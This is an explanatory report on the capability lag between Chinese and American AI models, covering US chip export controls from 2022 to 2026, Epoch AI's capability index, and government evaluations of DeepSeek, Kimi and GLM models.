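# How far Chinese AI models trail American ones, and what the gap says about chip export controls

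## The chip controls and the two readings of the gap

Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence for sales of the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China. Its export controls also cover the machines for making such chips and, since November 2026, some of the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Over the same years Chinese developers have released AI models that come close to the best American ones but remain behind them. This gap, or lag, is usually measured as the number of months between an American model reaching some level of ability and a Chinese model reaching it. Supporters and opponents of the controls both cite that number as evidence for their position.

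### Chips and models

A modern AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, that turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Developers find good values for the parameters through training, in which a computer runs huge amounts of text and other data through the model and, after each batch, adjusts the parameters slightly to improve its predictions. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) report in *Sovereign by necessity?* that Kimi K3, a Chinese model from July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters.

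No single chip could train a model of that size in a useful time. Developers connect thousands of chips in a data center and run them together for weeks or months, so it matters how fast each chip is and how fast the chips pass data to one another. Running the finished model also takes chips, because every answer is a new calculation. People in the field call this supply of computing power, for both training and use, "compute." A developer short of compute may have to build a smaller model, run fewer experiments or serve fewer customers, unless it finds ways to get more out of each chip.

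A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given date. The date matters because a model at the frontier in 2024 was well behind it by 2026.

Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters, or weights, and run the model on their own machines. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) contrasts these models with hosted models, which stay on the developer's servers. The developer can monitor how customers use a hosted model and cut off their access, but nobody can recall a downloaded copy, and outsiders can test it on their own chips for as long as they like.

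Distillation means training a model on the answers of a stronger one, which gives the weaker model some of the capabilities that the stronger one's developer paid to create. OpenAI and Anthropic have been trying to stop distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

### The developers

The main Chinese developers are DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. DeepSeek became known worldwide in January 2025 for R1, a model that works through a problem in steps before it answers. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, makes the Qwen models. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) counts more than 100 open-weight models that Alibaba released from the Qwen 2.5 family in 2024. Moonshot, a start-up, makes the Kimi models. Z.ai, also called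 Zhipu AI, makes the GLM series. The Business Times reported that GLM-5.4, released on 23 November 2026, has 750 billion parameters.

Their main American counterparts are OpenAI (the GPT models behind ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini) and SpaceXAI (Grok). All four keep their strongest models on their own servers. Meta was an early American supporter of open weights, but Woodward and Rogoyski think Chinese companies such as Moonshot and Alibaba now lead in open-weight models. Comparing open models with closed ones is therefore often close to comparing China with the United States, though American companies also publish open-weight models and a Chinese developer can keep a model closed.

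### The controls from 2022 to 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, administers the controls. It mostly requires sellers to apply for a licence rather than banning sales outright, and it publishes the policy it uses to review applications. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse a licence unless the applicant shows good reason to approve it. Under case-by-case review, they weigh each application without presuming denial. Washington can therefore ease or tighten the supply of a chip by changing the review policy, without changing the list of controlled chips.

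The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) justified the controls on military and human rights grounds. Officials wrote that China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, to design and test nuclear and other weapons, and to surveil its citizens.

| Date | Measure | What it stopped or allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022, in stages to 21 October | First broad chip rule | Stopped most sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and of certain chipmaking tools |
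| 17 October 2023; general start date 17 November | Tightened chip rule | Stopped sales of more chips, including the H800, a version that Nvidia had made for China |
| 13 January 2025 | Diffusion rule | Would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide; BIS dropped enforcement in May 2025 and formally withdrew most of the rule in November 2026 |
| 2025 | Restriction and release of the H20 | Stopped unlicensed sales of a weaker Nvidia chip for China, then allowed sales again |
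| 15 January 2026 | New review policy for H200-class chips | Allowed case-by-case licences for stronger chips, under conditions |
| 19 November 2026 | Remote-access rule | Stopped unlicensed supply of chips to data centers abroad that provide large amounts of compute to Chinese companies |

Much of this history consists of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closing routes that its earlier rules had left open. The 2022 rule covered the A100 and H100, the leading AI chips of Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market. Hetzner's *Nvidia thought it found a way around U.S. export bans* (2023) reported that Nvidia modified both chips for Chinese customers and renamed them. The new versions, the A800 and H800, stayed under the limit because they passed data between chips more slowly. A year later, BIS wrote in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that some uncontrolled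 chips "could provide nearly comparable AI model training capability". It added a test of performance density, a chip's computing power relative to its size, so that buyers could not get around the rule by using a larger number of smaller chips.

Nvidia (2023) told investors that the A800 and H800 now needed an export licence, as did the RTX 4090, a graphics card for video games. The government then brought the start date forward for several of Nvidia's chips, including the H800, according to Fox Business' *Nvidia says US sped up export curbs on AI chips*. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 relied on the H800, as Jin and colleagues note, so the models that made the company famous were built with chips Nvidia had designed to comply with the American rules at the time. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, was weaker still. When the government required licences for that too, Nvidia took a charge of several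 billion dollars on its inventory.

The diffusion rule would have set worldwide licensing requirements for advanced chips and added controls on the weights of some closed models, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes the aim as keeping advanced AI from malicious actors while still letting countries and companies that accepted security conditions buy large clusters of chips. Most companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but that month, amid protests from industry and American allies, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that the promised replacement stayed vague for some time.

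An older licence requirement remained in force after the diffusion rule ended. In guidance of 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) reminded exporters that they need a licence to supply advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China. A Chinese developer therefore could not avoid the requirement by taking delivery in Singapore or Malaysia, but it could rent access to chips abroad. BIS had advised in 2009 and 2014 that providing computing power over a network fell outside the export rules. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that until November 2026 the controls did not bar data centers in third countries from giving Chinese customers remote use of chips they could not import. The legal position of some past deals is now in dispute because the new rule on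 remote access contains statements about them that Morrison Foerster considers contestable.

The two rules of 2026 move policy in opposite directions. January's rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), opened case-by-case review to Nvidia's H200 and chips of similar or lesser power, which makes a licence possible but not guaranteed. To qualify, a chip must have a memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes per second and rate below 21,000 in total processing performance (TPP), a measure that combines the number of operations per second with the length in bits of the numbers involved. Shipments of a given chip to China may not exceed half of the shipments to customers in the United States, and they may not delay American orders. An independent American laboratory must test the chips, and the buyer must screen remote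 users. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, argued in a bureau statement that sales on these terms would strengthen the American technology ecosystem.

November's rule targeted the renting of chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) said the aim was to align the rules on remote access with the limits on physical shipment. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general.) An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data center that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies from China, Macau or any other country under an American arms embargo. An H200 rates below 21,000 TPP, so reaching that threshold takes more than 570 of them, which is few compared with the thousands in a large training run. BIS also saw a risk that chips bound for Indonesia,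 Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand would be diverted, so it extended licensing to them, with exceptions for American companies there.

Data centers that already served Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence, according to Morrison Foerster. That puts the deadline in mid-February 2027. Almost all estimates of the gap from 2024 to 2026 therefore cover a period when Chinese developers could still rent American chips abroad.

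A separate American order restricted access to AI models, but the dispute over the chip controls does not depend on it. In June 2026 the Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain licences before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from domestic ones, so it switched the models off for everyone, as Woodward and Rogoyski recount.

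### Two readings of the gap

Supporters of the controls, whom the press often calls hawks, want to keep or tighten them and cite the American lead as evidence that the controls work. They argue that Chinese developers have talent and money, so a shortage of advanced chips is a large part of the reason they still trail four years after the first rule. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, said in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that the November rule "will help protect America's lead in the AI race".

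Opponents want the controls loosened or dropped. They argue that the controls have cost American chipmakers sales and failed to hold China back, since Chinese developers have stayed within months of the frontier. Some add that the scarcity of chips has pushed Chinese companies to use their resources more efficiently and build their own technology.

### Two ways to count the months

The same test results can show more than one gap. Suppose the best American model scored 50 points on a test in January 2025, a newer one scored 65 in July 2025, and the best in January 2026 scores 80. If the best Chinese model then scores 65, it is 15 points behind, or six months behind.

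The backward-looking gap is the time since the best American model had the score that the best Chinese model has today. Here it is six months, because an American model reached 65 the previous July. Calculating this gap requires only the scores and release dates, with no assumption about the future.

The forward-looking gap is the time that the best Chinese developers will need to reach today's American frontier, in this case 80 points. It is a forecast that depends on how fast one expects them to improve. The American frontier rose by 15 points in the half-year after July 2025. If Chinese developers match that pace, they will need six months, and the two gaps will be equal. If they gain only one point a month, perhaps because they lack chips, they will need fifteen months. If better methods or distillation let them gain five points a month, they will need three. In January 2026, one analyst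 could therefore report a gap of six months and another a gap of fifteen while agreeing on every score. The American frontier will have moved on by the time a Chinese model scores 80, so neither figure is a forecast of when Chinese developers will catch up.

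## Time lags calculated from many benchmarks at once

To count the months between an American model and a Chinese one, an analyst needs scores for both on the same scale, over several years. A single benchmark (a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule) rarely provides them. A benchmark that was hard in 2023 is easy in 2026, and it cannot rank the best models once they all score close to 100%. Developers also choose which results to publish, so two models released in the same week may have few benchmarks in common.

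Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI progress, tries to solve both problems with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines benchmark results into one number for each model. The index uses more than 45 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Kimi K2*.

### How the index works

The method comes from educational testing, where examiners compare pupils who sat different exams. Suppose Ana scores 80% on an easy exam and Ben scores 60% on a hard one. These scores alone do not show who is stronger. But Carla sat both exams, scoring 90% on the easy one and 55% on the hard one. She did better than Ana and worse than Ben, so Ben is probably the strongest of the three. Item response theory (IRT) applies this reasoning to a whole table of results, estimating every test-taker's ability and every exam's difficulty together. In the ECI, the test-takers are AI models and the exams are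 benchmarks.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives each model one number, its capability *C*, which is its ECI score. Each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*, which sets how quickly results improve as capability rises. The expected result of a model on a benchmark, as a fraction between 0 and 1, is

expected result = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A benchmark's difficulty, *D*, is the capability, *C*, at which a model should score 50%, because the exponent is zero when the two are equal.

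Two benchmarks show the effect of the slope. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML's slope is 0.08 and ARC-AGI's is 0.21. A model with an ECI of 140 should get 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a model at 150 should get 59% and 72%. ARC-AGI separates models sharply when they are near its own difficulty, but only over a narrow range. A model's expected score rises from 20% to 80% over about 13 ECI points on ARC-AGI, compared with about 35 on WeirdML. Well outside ARC-AGI's range, models get almost everything wrong or almost everything right, so their scores give little indication of which is better.

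A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the results together. The fit is Bayesian, so it yields a range of plausible values for each number. Epoch AI reports the average as the model's score, along with the range that holds the middle 90% of the values. The fit uses only benchmark results and does not assume that newer models, or models built with more compute, are better. A model needs at least four results between 10% and 90% to get a score.

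The fit has no natural unit, so Epoch AI sets the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic's model of June 2024, and 150 to GPT-5, OpenAI's model of August 2025. Epoch AI notes that when the index launched, five points corresponded to about a doubling of the "time horizon" measured by the evaluation group METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time.

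### From a score to a number of months

Epoch AI calculates the backward-looking gap for each day. It takes the best Chinese score available that day, finds the last date on which the best American score was no higher, and counts the time since then. Scores within one point count as equal. From 2023 to the end of 2025, every model at the frontier was American, and the gap averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. It was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023.

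Four models from Epoch AI's late-2025 table show the arithmetic.

| Model | Country | Release date | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (first version) | United States | 25 March 2025 | 144.03 | 141.78–146.09 |
| o3 | United States | 16 April 2025 | 146.76 | 144.48–148.80 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | China | 25 July 2025 | 145.26 | 141.93–148.42 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | China | 6 November 2025 | 145.05 | 142.80–146.99 |

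Kimi K2 Thinking scored a little higher than Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which came out 7.4 months earlier, and lower than OpenAI's o3, which came out 6.7 months earlier, so its lag is between 6.7 and 7.4 months. Epoch AI's rule gives 6.7 months, because Gemini 2.5 Pro led until o3 came out. Qwen3-235B Thinking also scored between these two American models but came out in July, so its lag is only 3.3 to 4.0 months.

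The gap had grown between July and November because the best Chinese score had barely changed. The gap grows by one day every day until a Chinese developer releases a better model, and then it drops at once. On the day of a big Chinese release, the calculated gap will therefore fall from close to its highest of the season to close to its lowest.

The seven-month average stops in December 2025, but the scores in Epoch AI's analysis of frontier growth run to 1 September 2026. Applying the same daily rule to them gives an average gap of about six months for January to August 2026, with a range of 4.4 to 7.7 months. On their release days, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 trailed by 5.7 months in January, Z.ai's GLM-5.1 by 4.6 in April, Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max by 5.2 in May and Moonshot's Kimi K3 by 4.4 in July. The Chinese models Qwen 3.8 Max and an updated DeepSeek V4 Pro followed in August, scoring 156.42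 and 155.18, but neither beat Kimi K3's 157.33. By 1 September the gap had widened to 5.9 months.

The fall in the lag from seven months to six is weak evidence that Chinese developers are catching up. The long wait for a Chinese model to match GPT-4 raised the older average, and one month is well within the method's error.

### How much error a score carries

The best ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, according to Epoch AI. That is about 1.2 points a month, so a one-point error in a score changes the calculated lag by nearly a month.

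Kimi K2 Thinking's interval is 4.2 points wide, or 3.6 months of frontier progress, so its lag of about seven months could easily be five or nine. Kimi K3's interval, from 154.74 to 159.70, covers 4.3 months. Some intervals are much wider. In the late-2025 table, the interval for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, from September 2025, ran from 139.81 to 153.20, or more than 11 months. The American models have intervals too, and o3's overlaps with Kimi K2 Thinking's, so the scores do not show for certain which of the two was stronger.

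The rate for converting points to months is also an estimate. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI dated the acceleration to April 2024 and found growth of about 15 points a year since then, with a 90% interval of 13 to 18. A five-point difference equals 4.6 months at the slow end of that range and 3.3 months at the fast end.

The American lead is clear despite this uncertainty. An estimate of seven months, give or take two, still indicates a lag, and Epoch AI has found a lag on every day since 2023. But a single estimate of one or two months is hard to distinguish from no lag, and a one-month change in the lag from one model to the next means very little.

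Because of the rule for ties, a small change in score can change the lag sharply. Kimi K3 scored 1.22 points below OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, just outside the one-point limit for a tie, so its lag runs from GPT-5.4 Pro's release on 5 March and is 4.4 months. If it had scored a quarter of a point higher, the two models would have tied. The lag would then have run from 23 April, when OpenAI released a better model, and would have been 2.8 months.

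The scores of unchanged models also move, because Epoch AI refits the whole index when new results come in. In the late-2025 table, Kimi K2 Thinking was 1.7 points below o3. In the September 2026 table, it scores 146.11 and o3 scores 147.06, a gap of less than one point, so they count as equal under the rule. The lag on Kimi K2 Thinking's release day therefore falls from 6.7 months to 4.9.

*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that modelling assumptions determine the spacing of ECI scores, as they do for IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 need not equal the step from 115 to 130. Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so that ten points should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on it, but cautions that other things people care about may not rise in step with it. Even spacing is necessary for drawing a straight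 line through the scores or converting points into months, but not for placing a Chinese model between two American ones, which requires only that the index rank them correctly.

Averaging over many models reduces random error, but it doesn't remove a bias shared by all Chinese models, and such a bias may exist. Developers can tune a model to do well on public benchmarks, and Epoch AI cites some evidence that makers of open-weight models do this more aggressively. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, so their scores may be too high and the calculated gap too short. Some results in the index come from developers, and selective reporting could have the same effect. Epoch AI tries to limit this by running some benchmarks itself and collecting results from independent leaderboards.

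### Seven gaps for one model

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) reported that analysts had not expected so powerful a Chinese model until early 2027. K3 ranked third on the Intelligence Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, slightly behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Those two models were only weeks old, so the gap seemed to have nearly closed.

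scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, then worked out the gap in several ways. The author, a pseudonymous analyst, had only a day or so of test results to go on.

| How scaling01 measured the gap | Months |
|---|---|
| Backward-looking, Artificial Analysis index, neighbouring models | 1.2–1.6 |
| Backward-looking, Artificial Analysis index, trend lines | 2.9 |
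| Backward-looking, preliminary ECI, neighbouring models | 4.4–5.3 |
| Backward-looking, preliminary ECI, trend lines | 6.1 |
| Forward-looking to Claude Mythos Preview, Moonshot's own trend | 8.6 |
| Forward-looking to Claude Mythos Preview, Z.ai's own trend | 8.8 |
| Forward-looking to Claude Mythos Preview, trend of all leading Chinese models | 11 |

The estimated lag depends heavily on the choice of index. Both the 1.2–1.6 and the 4.4–5.3 months come from placing Kimi K3 between the American models just below and just above it, but the second range is more than three times as long. The Artificial Analysis index gives a lot of weight to coding and to agentic tasks, in which the model carries out several steps with software tools. Kimi K3 is good at both but much weaker elsewhere. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reported that it took first place in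 a ranking of web-page code, which people judge by preference, but solved only about 39% of the hardest tier of expert-level mathematics problems in FrontierMath, where some American models score close to 90%. The ECI leaves out preference rankings of this kind because its formula needs results between 0 and 1, so it omits one of Kimi K3's best results.

scaling01 prefers the ECI as a measure of general ability and treats the Artificial Analysis index as a measure of everyday usefulness. That seems a fair description of both. A company choosing a model to write its software may reasonably care more about the 1.5-month figure, while someone asking how far Chinese research is behind should care more about the ECI. Moonshot's own choice of benchmarks is a poor guide to either. Of the 35 that it published, 24 tested vision or agent tasks. None tested cyber skills, and scaling01 found no serious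 mathematics benchmark among them.

Comparing neighbouring models gives a different lag from comparing trend lines on the same index, because progress comes in steps with each new release. Trend lines smooth out the steps, so the result depends less on the date of any single release. They also smooth out real breakthroughs, so a Chinese developer that suddenly caught up would still appear to be behind for a while. Kimi K3 does not seem to have been such a breakthrough. Although the model was very large and impressive, thezvi noted in *On Kimi K3* that its preliminary ECI was exactly on the Chinese trend line.

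Any predicted date for China overtaking the United States depends largely on the choice of index. When scaling01's lines are extended into the future, the Chinese line crosses the American one in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index, but the lines never cross on the ECI.

The forward-looking figures are estimates of when Chinese models will match Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 but did not release to the public. The model had no ECI score, so scaling01 estimated one of 161 (90% interval 158 to 166) by converting its score on Anthropic's own version of the index. On their current trend, the leading Chinese models would reach 161 in March 2027 (90% range late December 2026 to mid-June 2027). Moonshot and Z.ai have been improving faster, and on their own trends would reach it in late December 2026.

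These forecasts start from April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. A forward-looking gap would normally start from Kimi K3's release in July, which gives 5.3 months on Moonshot's trend and 7.7 months on the trend of the leading Chinese models. This choice of starting date explains much of the apparent difference between the backward-looking and forward-looking figures.

Later data mostly confirmed the lag estimated from neighbouring models. Kimi K3's preliminary ECI was 155.53, which scaling01 calculated from a handful of results, some of them Moonshot's. By September, Epoch AI had scored it at 157.33, almost two points higher but still between OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex (156.22) and GPT-5.4 Pro (158.55), so the estimate remains 4.4 to 5.3 months. Comparing the September score with Epoch AI's trend line for the frontier gives 5.1 months, so about five months is the best single figure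 for Kimi K3's lag on its release day.

### Open models are not the same as Chinese models

Some of the best-known lag estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones, and readers often mistake them for estimates of the gap between China and the United States. Epoch AI found in October 2025 that open-weight models had trailed the frontier by an average of three months, or about seven ECI points, since January 2023. It found a lag of four months, or eight points, for 1 January to 28 May 2026.

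The three-month open-weight lag is less than half of the seven-month Chinese average, although the two cover nearly the same years and most leading Chinese models are open-weight. This is partly because American companies made some of the best open-weight models at the time. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B led open-weight models from July 2024 until September, when Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B scored a tenth of a point higher. While Meta led, the open-weight lag was shorter than the Chinese one.

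The measured lag also depends on how catching up is defined. For its 2026 figure, Epoch AI randomly resampled the benchmark results many times and refitted the index each time. It counted an open-weight model as level with an older closed one if the open-weight model came out ahead in at least 5% of the resamples. Under that rule, a model that is probably still weaker can count as having caught up. When Epoch AI instead required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the lag rose from four months to six.

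Chinese companies made the strongest open-weight models of early 2026, such as Kimi K2.5 and K2.6, and the stricter estimate of the open-weight lag, six months, agrees with the average Chinese lag of about six months for January to August. Giving open-weight models the benefit of the doubt lowers the estimate to four months. The open-weight and Chinese lags can differ even in 2026, because Alibaba offers some of its strongest Qwen models only as an online service.

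The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, also compares open-weight models with closed ones. It put the lag at four to seven months, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI innovations like Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8 Max*, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The institute's figures show the gap narrowing, while Epoch AI's open-weight figures show it widening slightly, but the two cover different periods and use different tests.

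### Models that the public cannot use

All these lags are measured between release dates. This is a reasonable way to estimate how far apart developers first had a capability only if American and Chinese companies wait about equally long before releasing a model. If American companies wait two months on average and Chinese companies wait two weeks, the gap between finished models is a month and a half longer than the gap between released ones.

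The wait can be substantial. Anthropic's employees had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the announcement, according to company documentation cited by scaling01, though it may not have been the version announced. In the online discussion *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, one participant excluded Mythos and put the gap at under two months, arguing that Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, from April, had overtaken Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February, on the Artificial Analysis index. Another replied that the true gap was about six months, arguing that Anthropic already had Mythos in February, whereas Moonshot had probably released Kimi K2.6 within a couple of weeks of finishing it.

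Withheld models do not always change the backward-looking gap much. If Mythos Preview were added to the index with its February date, it would be the first American model to score above Kimi K3, but only nine days ahead of GPT-5.4 Pro, which came out on 5 March. Kimi K3's shortest possible lag would rise from 4.4 months to 4.7. Withheld models have a larger effect on the position of the frontier that Chinese developers still have to reach. RANE's *Moonshot's K3 Matches Capabilities of Advanced U.S. AI Models* (2026) points out that a ranking that puts Kimi K3 third leaves Mythos out because the public cannot use it.

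American companies had safety, commercial and competitive reasons to hold models back in 2026, according to Epoch AI. The government also restricted access to some models. The June licence order led Anthropic to switch off two models, and officials initially told OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to selected partners, according to Fortune. In July, scaling01 suspected that Anthropic and OpenAI had already finished training much larger successors, and that Kimi K3 looked close to the frontier mainly because those models were not yet out. This was a guess at the time, but it shows how the gap between laboratories can be larger than the gap between their public models.

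It is harder to establish whether Chinese developers hold models back, but they have less reason to than American ones. Companies such as Moonshot and Z.ai build their reputations by publishing their models' weights, and scaling01 thinks that American companies spend perhaps a month longer on safety testing. Alibaba keeps the weights of some models private but sells access to them, so outsiders can still test them. The claim that Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 within two weeks of finishing it is an inference, not based on any published internal date.

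Chinese models can also be missing from the index because Epoch AI has not scored them yet. DeepSeek released V4-Pro on 24 April 2026, but Epoch AI's table from the end of May still had no score for it. It later received 149.24, below Kimi K2.6, so its absence did not affect the measured gap. Leaving out a stronger model would have made China look further behind than it was. The known cases of withholding are American, so release dates more likely understate the American lead than overstate it. The size of the effect is unclear, because a six-week delay is documented for one model but nobody outside the companies can calculate an average.

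## Tests by the US and UK governments

Epoch AI relies on existing benchmark results, including some that developers chose to publish. Government testers can run every model themselves under the same conditions. They can also use held-out benchmarks, whose questions stay secret so that developers cannot train their models on them. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology, does this testing. Its British counterpart is the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

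### DeepSeek and Kimi K2 Thinking in 2025

In September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model beat DeepSeek V3.1, the strongest of the three, on almost every performance test. The gap was largest in software engineering and cyber tasks (such as finding weaknesses in software), where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks. CAISI's announcement did not include an estimate of the lag in months.

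In scores that CAISI published that December, the difference varied widely by subject. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 89.8% and V3.1 scored 89.0%. On Cybench, a set of security challenges, GPT-5 scored 73.5% and V3.1 scored 40.0%.

The December evaluation was mainly about Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025. CAISI judged it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, but only a modest improvement on V3.1. It scored 84.3% on a set of competition mathematics problems, far above the 66.7% scored by Opus 4, which Anthropic had released more than five months earlier, in May 2025. But it still trailed Opus 4 in practical work with software. It scored 56.2% on SWE-Bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software bugs, and 50.5% on the security test CVE-Bench, while Opus 4 scored 66.7% on both.

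### Eight months or two for DeepSeek V4 Pro

DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April 2026. According to the company's own technical report, the model was about as capable as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI (2026) tested V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five domains and concluded that it was about eight months behind the frontier, roughly level with GPT-5 from August 2025.

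| Domain | Benchmark | Questions | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | Public | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Verified | Public | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| Software engineering | PortBench | Held-out | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | Public | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | Public | 96% | 91% | 90% |
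| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private set) | Held-out | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | Public | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | Public | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | Public | 99% | 94% | 96% |

The choice of tests explains most of the difference between the two-month and eight-month estimates. V4 Pro did about as well as Opus 4.6 on the six public tests that don't cover cybersecurity. It was ahead on four, one point behind on GPQA-Diamond and five points behind on SWE-Bench Verified. Those six results alone would probably support DeepSeek's estimate. Opus 4.6 led by 14 to 17 points on the other three tests, none of which were in DeepSeek's report. DeepSeek could not have included one of them, PortBench, because CAISI built it and keeps it secret.

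There is no sign that DeepSeek inflated its scores. CAISI reproduced the company's result on GPQA-Diamond, partly to check that it was running the model correctly. DeepSeek had reported results from tests where its model was strong, as most developers do.

V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by much more on PortBench, a held-out test, than on tests that use public material. PortBench asks a model to rewrite a program in a different programming language, and V4 Pro scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78%. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that anyone can download, V4 Pro scored 90% to GPT-5.5's 96%. Some of the difference between these gaps is an artefact, because no model can beat a score of 90% by more than ten points. A fairer comparison is with SWE-Bench Verified, another software test, which draws on public code from GitHub. V4 Pro was seven points behind GPT-5.5 on that test, compared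 with 34 points on PortBench.

Tuning models to public tests would produce this pattern, but so would weakness at long tasks. PortBench is both secret and long. CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of security puzzles, is also long, and it had the widest gap in the table, 39 points, even though it is public. (V4 Pro's score on it is an estimate from part of the test.) Chinese models were also weakest at practical software work in the 2025 results. ARC-AGI-2 is better evidence for tuning, since its puzzles are short and self-contained and V4 Pro still trailed by 33 points. Both causes probably contribute, but nine benchmarks are too few to show how much each does.

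The eight-month lag also depends on how CAISI weighted the nine tests. It gave each of the five domains equal weight, and each benchmark equal weight within its domain. ARC-AGI-2 and CTF-Archive-Diamond therefore count for a fifth each, because each is alone in its domain, while each of the three mathematics contests counts for a fifteenth. Weighting domains equally is sensible, since three similar mathematics contests should not count three times, but it gives half of the total weight to the three tests on which V4 Pro did worst. If all nine tests counted equally, those three would carry a third of the weight, and the lag would probably be shorter.

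### What a difference of 460 points means

To combine the tests, CAISI used a simpler relative of Epoch AI's method, fitted to individual tasks instead of whole benchmarks. GPT-5.5 came out at 1,260 points, Opus 4.6 at 999 and V4 Pro at 800. On this scale, 400 points mean a tenfold difference in the odds of solving a task, where the odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. For GPT-5.5 and V4 Pro,

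ratio of odds = 10^((1260 − 800) / 400) = 10^1.15 ≈ 14

On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5's odds of success are about 14 to one, so it solves the task about 93% of the time. Each model's score has a margin of error of 28 points. Allowing for both margins, the ratio of the models' odds is between roughly 11 and 18, and GPT-5.5's success rate on such a task is between 92% and 95%.

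None of the nine benchmarks shows a gap as wide as 50% against 93%, mainly because a benchmark mixes tasks of many difficulties. Suppose both models always solve a third of the tasks and never solve another third, and that on the remaining tasks V4 Pro succeeds 50% of the time and GPT-5.5 93%. V4 Pro would then score 50% overall and GPT-5.5 about 64%, although their difference in ability is the full 460 points.

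The gap in points is also a poor measure of the lag in time. Of the 460 points, 261 separate GPT-5.5 from Opus 4.6, two American models released less than three months apart. CAISI estimated the lag in months by finding the older American model that V4 Pro matches, GPT-5. It also fitted trend lines to each country's leading models and found the American line ahead by roughly the same eight months.

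Epoch AI's index supports CAISI's placing of V4 Pro near GPT-5, since the two models score within a point of each other. V4 Pro was the most capable Chinese model that CAISI had evaluated by April 2026, but Kimi K2.6 scored higher on Epoch's index, so V4 Pro was probably not China's best model at the time. Eight months is a good estimate of V4 Pro's lag, but probably somewhat too long for China's best model.

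### GLM-5.2 and a change in the tests

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rated it level with GPT-5.2, from December 2025, in overall ability, which makes the lag about six months.

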